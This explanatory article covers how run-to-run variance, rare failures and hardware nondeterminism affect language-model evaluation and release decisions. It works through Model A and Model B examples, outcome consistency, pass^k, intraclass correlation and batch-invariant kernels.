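# Variance, rare failures and average accuracy in deciding whether to release a language model

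## Why the same average score can describe two different models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models, as does a growing range of software that answers customers, books flights or edits code. A person who sends one of these systems the same request twice will often get two different answers. The answers may differ only in wording, or one may be right and the other wrong.

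Companies test a model before they put it into use, and they usually summarize the results as an average, the share of test tasks the model got right. Because the average doesn't show how much the results vary, two models with the same score can behave so differently that a company could give a job to one and not the other. Some researchers therefore want release decisions to be based on how much a model's results vary, or how badly it sometimes fails, as well as on its average score.

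### How a model picks its words

Software splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to one.

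The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the prompt "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. For "all", *e* to the power of 1.2 is 3.32, and dividing by the total for the four words, 7.49, gives a probability of 0.44. The other three words have probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

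The software still has to choose one token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one, here "all". It adds that token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next position, and this repeats until the answer ends. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice, a single different token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Jurafsky and Martin report that practitioners still avoid it with large models because the text is generic and often repetitive. The usual method is sampling, in which the software draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. "All" then comes up 44 times in 100 and "that" 8 times. But plain sampling can produce strange sentences, because a real vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens. Each one is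 rare, but together they turn up often enough to cause problems.

Sampling temperature is the setting between these extremes. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. Division by a number below 1 stretches the gaps between the scores, which favours the leading token; division by a number above 1 squeezes them. In the four-word example of Jurafsky and Martin the probabilities move like this:

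| Next token | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches 1. That is why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

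The random draws come from a generator of random-looking numbers, and the sampling seed is the number that starts the generator. The same seed should produce the same sequence of draws, and so the same text. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* gives an example in which an older model is asked for a story about how the universe began. Without a seed, three requests produce three different stories. With the seed set to 42, two of the three openings match word for word, while the third starts the same way and then diverges. Microsoft therefore describes reproducibility with a seed as a best effort, not a guarantee.

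Some users also cannot turn the randomness down. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, one recent Anthropic model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting at all, so a company that builds on it cannot choose greedy decoding.

### Runs, agents and average accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as "a single test with defined inputs and success criteria". A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one complete attempt by a model at one task. Testers often make several runs of each task because the results vary from one run to the next.

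A run is one reply when the task is a quiz question, but it can be far longer for an agent. An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as search, code or a database. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that an agent decides for itself how to approach a task. Testers mark agents by what they did. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end a run with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the run counts as a success only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. The score also depends on the surrounding software that feeds the model information and carries out its tool calls.

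Average accuracy is the share of runs that succeed across all the tasks in a benchmark. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that people read this number in two ways, as accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark or as accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A company that wants to use a model nearly always cares about the wider population, because its customers will not ask the model benchmark questions.

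The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, writes in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that it most often reports average pass rates, and concedes that these alone can hide important nuances.

### Model A and Model B

Two hypothetical models both have an average accuracy of 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Model A solves the same 60 tasks on every run and fails the other 40. Model B has a 60% chance of solving any task on any run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) use this contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to argue that accuracy leaves out something a user needs to know.

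Running each task once will not distinguish the two models, because Model A scores 60 and Model B scores close to 60. Running each task five times will distinguish them, because Model A succeeds on a given task either all five times or never, while Model B usually succeeds two, three or four times and cannot be relied on to solve any task.

Now suppose the 100 tasks are requests to an airline, and an operator (a company that builds a service on a model) has to decide what to do with each model. The operator might see from Model A's list that it always handles seat changes and name corrections, and always fails on refunds for tickets with several legs. The operator can then give Model A the seat changes and name corrections and send the refunds to staff. Model A gets all of its assigned work right despite its score of 60, and its engineers know which 40 failures to investigate.

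Model B has no such dividing line, so four in ten requests will still fail whichever ones the operator gives it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy and on the same facts, and approves it three times and denies it twice. A customer who is denied the refund has a grievance against the company, and possibly a legal claim.

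Model A's advantage depends on the operator being able to tell, before the model starts, whether it can handle a new request. This is easy if the 60 solvable tasks share some visible feature, such as the type of request. If nobody can find a pattern, the operator knows only how Model A does on 100 old tasks and can't predict whether it will succeed on the next customer's request.

A programmer with a good set of automatic checks, however, should prefer Model B, because they can run it on a task until an attempt passes, as one eventually will. Model A would fail the same 40 tasks however many times it tried. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write software, makes the same distinction between users who can sample several attempts and verify them, and users who need a single attempt to be right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) likewise says that the better model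 depends on whether a job needs one success or success every time. The accuracy figure therefore can't determine which model is better for a given job. The airline needs success every time, because it can't attempt a refund five times and keep the best result.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. The contrast also fades as scores rise, since a model that solves every task every time is both A and B. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the distinction disappears at perfect accuracy but think this matters little in practice, because developers keep writing harder benchmarks. The distinction arguably still matters near perfect accuracy. At 99%, a model like A always fails the same task, which the operator can learn to avoid, while a model like B fails about one request in a hundred,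 and it could be any of them.

### Where the variation comes from

Four things can make results differ. Sampling is designed to draw different tokens for the same prompt. Rewording changes the prompt, and an agent may then do different things even though the customer wants the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Hardware and serving can cause tiny rounding differences when a provider's machines process many users' requests together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that these differences can tip a close choice between two tokens even under greedy decoding. The training seed, which is separate from the sampling seed, fixes random choices made during training, such as the model's starting values and the order of its data, so training twice with the same recipe but different seeds produces two somewhat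 different models.

Training ends before anyone uses the model, so the variation it causes appears as differences between models, not between customers of the same model. The other sources of variation are present in everyday use, and a test may capture only some of them. If a laboratory repeats each prompt word for word, the model could look exactly like Model A. But if its successes depend on that wording, customers who phrase the request in their own way will see results much closer to Model B's.

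### Who decides on a release, and on what evidence

A release decision is the choice of whether to put a model into use, for whom and for what. The developer, the company that trained the model, decides whether to offer it and to which customers. The operator, a company that might build on it, decides whether to do so, which jobs to give it and how closely people should check its work. Either company can approve a model with limits. For example, the airline could let Model B draft replies for an employee to approve, where an inconsistent draft is a nuisance, but not let it issue refunds unattended.

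Operators rely mainly on their own tests. Anthropic, which sells models to such companies, describes teams that automatically run an agent through hundreds of scenarios before they ship a change. Some of these tests measure new abilities and start with a low pass rate. Others check that the agent can still do everything it did before, and teams expect it to pass nearly 100% of them. According to Anthropic, a team with such tests can learn a new model's strengths and switch to it within days, while a team without them needs weeks of checking. Once the agent is live, teams also gather evidence from monitoring and user research.

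Outside testers also supply evidence, and policymakers increasingly emphasize independent testing before deployment, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a trade-press report from July 2026. In its guide for these third-party testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells them to match the statistic to the purpose, using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. The Network also warns that summary figures such as mean accuracy are not enough on their own, and asks testers to keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs.

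### The proposal under test

Rabanser and colleagues go further, suggesting that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a closed pilot to real use, much as an aircraft system must meet certification requirements before it enters service. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to the US government's draft guidance on benchmarks, also recommends that reliability thresholds inform deployment decisions. It recommends that test reports include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity among failures, because a reply in the wrong format and a deleted production database count as one failure each in an average.

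The proposal is to judge a release by variance or rare failures as well as average accuracy. A variance rule would be based on how closely repeated runs of the same task agree, and a rare-failure rule on how likely a severe failure is and how much damage it would do. Rabanser and colleagues do not present such thresholds as sufficient. They warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that an agent can consistently pursue something its user never wanted. They also accept that some products need variety, such as brainstorming tools, which are useless if they return the same ideas every time.

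The "or" in the proposal matters because the two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Model A would pass any test of consistency, even if one of the 40 tasks it always fails erased the customer database every time. Model B would fail the same test even if all its errors were harmless.

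## How variance is measured when a task is passed or failed

A company that wants repeated runs to agree must first decide what counts as agreement. One run may end with "Your refund is approved" and the next with "We have approved your refund", even though the customer gets the same amount of money both times.

### Three standards of sameness

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standards. One is bitwise determinism, under which the same input always gives exactly the same output text. An engineer who has changed the software around a model can then resend saved prompts and trace any altered reply to the change. This standard is hard to meet because the software has to use greedy decoding, add numbers in a fixed order, and run on the same hardware with the same version of the model. In their example, a model continues "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with a probability of 0.500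 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". A rounding difference of a thousandth is enough to change which word the model picks.

Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same, even though individual outputs differ. An agent that approves a certain refund in 60% of runs this week and 60% next week meets this standard, even though nobody can predict what it will decide on the next run.

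Semantic stability means that the meaning or result stays the same even when the wording differs, as in the two refund messages. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which the final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, often varied much less from run to run than the text around it. They call semantic stability the weakest of the three standards, but a model can meet distributional reproducibility without it. The hypothetical Model B, which passes every task 60% of the time, for example, has perfectly reproducible frequencies but very unstable results.

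A pass/fail test checks a coarse kind of semantic stability. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, compare the company's database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in. Two runs that leave the database in the right state both pass, however differently the agent phrased its replies. But all failures look alike too. An agent that refunds the wrong amount in one run and cancels the wrong order in the next has failed twice, so on this scoring its results agree. (Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance and not from a consistent mistake, is a separate measure for this reason.)

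### Splitting the variance

Give a run a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and suppose that a model passes a task with probability *p*. The mean score is then *p*. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A pass lies 1 − *p* above the mean and happens with probability *p*, while a fail lies *p* below it and happens with probability 1 − *p*, so the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

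The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model passes half the time. It is 0.24 at a success rate of 60%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero for a task that the model always passes or always fails. On a single task, the success rate determines the variance, so the variance adds no information. We can work out the success rate from the variance only if we also know whether the model passes more often than it fails.

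A benchmark has many tasks with different success rates, and the average accuracy *A* is the mean of those rates. If a tester picks a task at random and runs it once, the result is still a 1 or a 0, and the chance of a 1 is *A*. The total variance is therefore *A*(1 − *A*). It has two parts:

- Within-task variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, which equals *A* minus the average of *p*².
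- Between-task variance is the variance of the success rates themselves, which equals the average of *p*² minus *A*².

Adding the two cancels the average of *p*² and leaves *A* − *A*², which is again *A*(1 − *A*). Wang (2025) calls these two parts "prediction variance" and "data variance" in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

Accuracy determines the total variance, so two models with the same accuracy can differ only in how that variance divides. The table shows this division for Models A and B, and for a Model C that lies between them.

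| Model | Success rates on 100 tasks | Within-task variance | Between-task variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 tasks at 100%, 40 at 0% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 50 tasks at 90%, 50 at 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| B | 100 tasks at 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

The chance that two runs of the same task give different results is twice the within-task variance. A customer who sends Model B the same request twice gets one success and one failure 48% of the time, compared with 30% for Model C and 0% for Model A.

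In principle, the total variance can be split in any proportion within and between tasks, but real models may cluster around one split. Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared many models on tests with right and wrong answers and found that one simple family of curves described how success rates varied across tasks. Those curves imply that half the total variance is within tasks and half is between them. For a model at 60% accuracy, each half would be 0.12. Some models depart from this pattern, so a company can't reliably predict the within-task variance from accuracy alone and can learn something by measuring it. Wang's comparisons of pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, show that the split changes with the sampling temperature. The within-task variance was larger at 0.8 and the between-task variance was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

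### Outcome consistency and its limits

Rabanser and colleagues turn within-task variance into a score from 0 to 1 called outcome consistency. Each task gets (2*p* − 1)², and the score is the average over all tasks. A task gets 1 if the model always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the model passes it half the time. Because (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the within-task variance. Model A scores 1, Model C 0.40 and Model B 0.04.

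The factor of four comes from dividing the variance by 0.25, the largest value it can take. In an early preprint, Rabanser and colleagues instead divided each task's variance by *p*(1 − *p*), which for a pass/fail task is practically the same as the variance. Every task with mixed results therefore got the same value, whether the agent had passed one run in five or three in five. They thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation, and in the later version they divide by 0.25.

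Outcome consistency still depends partly on accuracy. The average of a set of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, so the score cannot fall below (2*A* − 1)². That floor is 0.04 at an accuracy of 60%, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.81 at 95%. If a company required a score of at least 0.8, every model with an accuracy above about 95% would pass, however its failures were spread. A model that failed every task every time would also pass, with a perfect score of 1. The score is therefore most useful for comparing models of similar accuracy.

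A small number of runs also pushes the score up, because testers don't know a task's true success rate and have to use the rate they observe. A task with a true success rate of 50% has a true score of 0. Five runs of that task can produce 32 equally likely sequences of passes and fails. In 20 of them the runs split three to two, which gives a score of 0.04. In 10 they split four to one, which gives 0.36, and in 2 all five runs agree, which gives 1. The expected score is therefore 0.2.

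With *K* runs per task, the expected score is too high by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. With five runs, Model B would appear to score about 0.23 while Model A would still score 1, so the two models would look more alike than they are. A tester can remove the bias by multiplying the observed variance by *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 1.25 for five runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and put the observed rates into the formula without this correction, so an agent that passed or failed each task by coin toss would score about 0.2 on their scale.

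### Variance as a share of the total

Testers can also report the split as an intraclass correlation, which psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree. It is the between-task variance divided by the total variance, so it is 1 for Model A, 0.375 for Model C and 0 for Model B. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose reporting it next to accuracy. They give the example of two agents that are both 73% accurate but have intraclass correlations of 0.66 and 0.30, and describe the second agent's behaviour as unpredictable.

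In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with web search, GPT-4o and GPT-5, 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The table shows the 26 hardest questions. The within-task variances and outcome consistency scores are calculated from their published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Within-task variance | Outcome consistency | Floor at that accuracy | Intraclass correlation |
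|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.043 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.094 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the intraclass correlation that GPT-5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o. But two runs of GPT-5 on the same question disagreed about 19% of the time, against 9% for GPT-4o, whose runs agreed because nearly all of them failed. The intraclass correlation adjusts for this by measuring how far outcome consistency is above its floor, as a fraction of the distance from the floor to 1. GPT-4o was about 0.08 above its floor out of a possible 0.25, and GPT-5 was 0.61 above its floor out of a possible 0.99.

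The intraclass correlation is misleading when a model succeeds on nearly every run. A model that passes every task 99% of the time has an intraclass correlation of 0, because its success rate does not differ between tasks, even though two of its runs disagree only 2% of the time. Mustahsan and colleagues label values below 0.50 as poor reliability, but note that a low value can also mean that the tasks are too similar in difficulty. When one agent replaces another inside a larger system, they advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. This advice is harder to accept, because a company running Model A, which always fails 40 tasks, would then have to distrust a replacement that succeeded 99% of the time on all 100 tasks.

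This statistic is also too high when each question is run only a few times. With two runs, some questions look easy and others hard by chance, and the formula counts these chance differences as real ones. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues obtained 0.43 from two runs per question, 0.34 from eight and 0.30 from 64. They found that the value settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest.

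Published intraclass correlations can also differ in what they compare. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same name for differences between configurations of an agent working on one task. A high value there means a tester can tell the configurations apart with few runs. The paper's formula implies that, at a value of 0.3, a tester needs ten runs of each configuration before 80% of the variance in the averaged scores reflects real differences rather than luck.

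### One success or success every time

Let *p* be the chance that a single run of a task succeeds. The measure pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and it suits programmers who can check several attempts. The measure pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, *p*^*k*, and it suits airlines that get only one attempt. For a benchmark, testers average either figure over the tasks.

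Model A's pass@*k* and pass^*k* are both 60% at any *k*, because repeating a task never changes its result. Model B's scores depend heavily on *k*. Its pass@8 is above 99.9% and its pass^8 is about 1.7%.

The gap in pass^8 applies to eight runs of the same task. If eight different requests arrive at random, the chance that all succeed is 0.6^8, or 1.7%, for both models. Model A does better over a day's work only if the operator avoids giving it the 40 impossible tasks.

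Yao and colleagues estimate pass^*k* by running a task more than *k* times and counting combinations of runs. Suppose an agent passes three of five runs. The five runs form ten pairs, and both runs passed in three of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.30. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36. That method overestimates pass^2 on average, for the same reason that outcome consistency is too high with few runs. For pass@2, the tester counts the pairs in which both runs failed. Only one of the ten pairs did, so the estimate is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

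The τ-bench results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, made the measure well known. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Much better models have since replaced it, so the numbers are now useful mainly as a worked example.

GPT-4o's pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had been a pure Model B, with the same success rate on every task, and would have stayed at 61% if it had been a pure Model A. Its actual pass^8, just under 25%, is well between the two. GPT-4o was therefore certain to succeed on at most 28 of the 115 tasks, since every such task counts in full towards pass^8. For example, a success rate of 90% on 55% of the tasks and 25% on the other 45% would roughly fit both the 61% average and the actual pass^8.

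The first two values of pass^*k* are enough to split the variance into its within-task and between-task parts. Since pass^1 is the average of *p* and pass^2 is the average of *p*², the difference between them is the within-task variance. Sierra, the company that made *τ-bench*, lists a slightly different set of GPT-4o retail runs on the benchmark's results page, with 0.604 for pass^1 and 0.491 for pass^2. The within-task variance is 0.113 and the total is 0.239, which leaves 0.126 between tasks. This is close to the even split that Wang's curves imply, and it gives an outcome consistency of about 0.55. The square root of 0.126 is 0.35, so the success rates of individual tasks were typically about 35 percentage points above or below the average.

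Some of this variation came from the simulated customer rather than GPT-4o. The customer was a second language model, which Yao and colleagues ran at a temperature of 1 while they ran the agent at 0. The agent therefore read different messages from one run to the next, and a vague or mistaken customer could cause it to fail. If the answer key for a task is wrong, however, a competent agent fails the task on every run, which lowers accuracy and makes the agent look more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in them.

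### Error bars

Benchmark scores often come with an error bar, such as 60% plus or minus 5 points, and readers may take a wide bar as a sign of an erratic model. But the bar describes how well the tester knows the average. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the measured average as

between-task variance/*n* + within-task variance/(*nK*),

and its square root is the standard error. One run of 100 tasks gives Models A and B the same standard error, 4.9 points. With 24 runs of each task, Model A's standard error is still 4.9 points, while Model B's has shrunk to 1 point. The less consistent model now has the narrower error bar, although its customers are no better off.

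Model A's error bar stays wide however many times the tasks are repeated, because the 100 tasks are only a sample of what customers might ask, and another sample might contain 55 or 65 tasks that the model can solve. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The choice of questions gives each score a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is no evidence that the second model is better. If the tester cares only about these exact questions, the between-task term drops out and Model A's error bar shrinks to zero.

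Some testers wrongly compute error bars only from the spread between repeated runs, which leaves out the variation from the choice of questions. Wang criticises the makers of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for this. Others wrongly divide by the total number of runs, as if each were a new task. Mustahsan and colleagues give such a formula earlier in the same paper. With five runs per task, this formula would cut Model A's standard error from 4.9 to 2.2 points, even though the last four runs only repeated the first.

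The two kinds of measurement also require different uses of a testing budget. With a fixed number of runs, a tester can estimate the average most precisely by using as many different tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with four runs each can give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Using as many tasks as possible would mean running each task only once, which makes it impossible to separate the within-task variance from the rest. A company that wants to measure both the average and the within-task variance therefore has to repeat at least some of its tasks.

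Repeated runs do help a tester compare two models. If both models answer the same questions, question difficulty largely cancels out, and much of the remaining noise comes from chance variation between runs of the same question. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. A tester who treats the two scores as unrelated needs an 11-point gap to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many runs reduces that gap to between 2 and 4 points.

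### Differences in how an agent works

An agent can pass every run and still work differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles online orders and sometimes charges the customer's card before it checks the stock. If something interrupts it halfway, the customer may have paid for an item the shop doesn't have. In their study of 15 models, they report three measures of such differences alongside outcome consistency.

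Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and reaches its maximum if the runs share no action types. It doesn't measure differences in order. To measure those, Rabanser and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose a coding agent searches, searches again, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, searches and tests in the next. The proportions match, so the divergence is 0. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two changes, so the edit distance is 0.5.

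The variation in cost, time or number of tool calls is its standard deviation divided by its mean. Three runs that cost $1, $2 and $3 have a mean of $2 and a standard deviation of $1, which gives 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. Such an agent is hard to budget for even if both answers are right. They count only successful runs, because an agent that gives up early would otherwise look cheap.

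High values on the first two measures are not always a fault. An agent that finds another way to do a task when a website is down will follow a different sequence of actions than it did the day before. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving those measures out of the overall score where such flexibility is useful.

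## Differences caused by hardware and serving

Even under greedy decoding, the same prompt often gives different texts, because rounding when computers add numbers slightly changes the token probabilities from run to run.

### How server load changes a sum

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. If it keeps three digits, it adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds that to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. So (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). In a demonstration in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in many different orders gives 102 different totals, all extremely close to the exact total of zero.

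A language model computes each token's score by adding up thousands of products. It does this on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations at once. Small programs called kernels divide each sum among the parts of the chip, and in many kernels the division depends on how much work is waiting.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a chip with two parts. If the chip is handling one request, the kernel sends a + b to one part and c + d to the other, so that neither sits idle, and then adds the two subtotals. If there are four requests, both parts are already busy, so a single part adds a, b, c and d in turn. Both methods are correct, but their results can differ because of rounding.

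Providers run many customers' requests in one batch because this makes better use of expensive chips. The batch size keeps changing as requests arrive and finish, so the same prompt may share the chip with three other requests at night and two hundred at midday. The number of other requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, although their content doesn't enter the calculation for that prompt.

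### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the probabilities affects which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied, like "eggs" and "butter" in the recipe example. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different hardware setup, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

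In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these probabilities directly, with 50 runs for each combination of model, chip and batch size. The raw scores varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because of how softmax converts scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes the probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when the tokens are tied and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%.

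About 90% of the probabilities that Fu and colleagues recorded varied by less than 0.01%. This is only partly reassuring, because the figure mostly describes tokens that the model was unlikely to choose. They recorded the ten most likely tokens at each position, and roughly 90% of those had a probability below 0.1.

A long answer contains many positions where the top two tokens are nearly tied and their order can flip. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then repeated them on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs stopped matching almost immediately after the first difference.

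### The concurrency explanation and its correction

Concurrency is a common explanation for these differences. The parts of a GPU work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order, so if the chip adds their results as they arrive, the order of addition is random. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, attributing the order to "thread scheduling", the chip's allocation of work.

Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, corrected the concurrency explanation in September 2025. Some kernels do add results in order of arrival, but a language model normally doesn't use them when it generates text. When the same GPU repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were bit-for-bit identical. A server that received the same set of requests again would also return the same answers, but a customer can't arrange this because the other requests come from other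 customers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) repeats the correction and calls the concurrency explanation incomplete.

To prevent differences caused by batch size, engineers can write batch-invariant kernels, which divide each sum the same way however many requests are running and still let the chip work in parallel.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, using greedy decoding and asking for 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

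The first difference between the texts did not change the facts, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment covered one prompt and one model, and it counted texts without checking whether later differences introduced errors.

### How often the result changes

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, had already measured text and answers separately. They ran five models ten times on each multiple-choice question from eight tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Their total agreement rate is the share of questions on which all ten runs agree. They calculated it for both the raw text, where a single different character counts as disagreement, and the answer a program extracted from it. The models are now old, but the gap between the two rates is still informative.

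| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, humorous changes to names | 0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, college mathematics | 0% | 22.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7.0% |

On the task about names, GPT-4o never produced the same text all ten times for a question, but it nearly always chose the same option. On college mathematics, it changed its choice on half the questions. Comparing the texts would have made the two tasks look equally unstable.

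On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 points of accuracy. Atil and colleagues also report a gap of about 70 points between pass@10 (right at least once) and pass^10 (right all ten times). Zhao and colleagues repeat this figure as a gap between observed outcomes, but no two runs were that far apart.

Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the hardware. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, using greedy decoding. Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated these runs in different number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format keeps about seven.

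The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. In BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 configurations. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If a model passed or failed every problem by coin toss, its score would have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points on 30 problems and 2.2 points on 500.

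The effect on that model's AIME answers was severe, but the headline figure is weak evidence about other models or longer tests. On the four other benchmarks, the standard deviations in BF16 ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points. In 32-bit arithmetic, they were zero on AIME'24 and at most 0.8 points on any benchmark. The extra digits make rounding differences smaller and so less likely to reverse a near-tie.

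On MATH500 in BF16, the reasoning model's text differed between configurations on more than 90% of the problems, while its accuracy barely changed. Average accuracy can stay steady when new passes and new failures cancel out, so it helps to count changed answers directly. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

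Response length can also vary, even when the answer doesn't. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the length of the reasoning model's response to each AIME'24 problem varied across the 12 configurations, and the standard deviation averaged about 9,200 tokens. Variation this large would noticeably affect the bill of an operator that pays by the token.

Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling, at a temperature of 0.7, and attributed most of the remaining spread between configurations to rounding. Their results only weakly support that, and the effect of hardware is hard to see once sampling is switched on. The reasoning model's average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points with 16 runs of each AIME'24 problem and 0.4 points with 64 runs. If the within-task variance was 0.1, chance alone would produce standard deviations of about 1.4 and 0.7 points.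 At 64 runs the spread was larger in 32-bit arithmetic than in BF16, the opposite of what rounding would cause.

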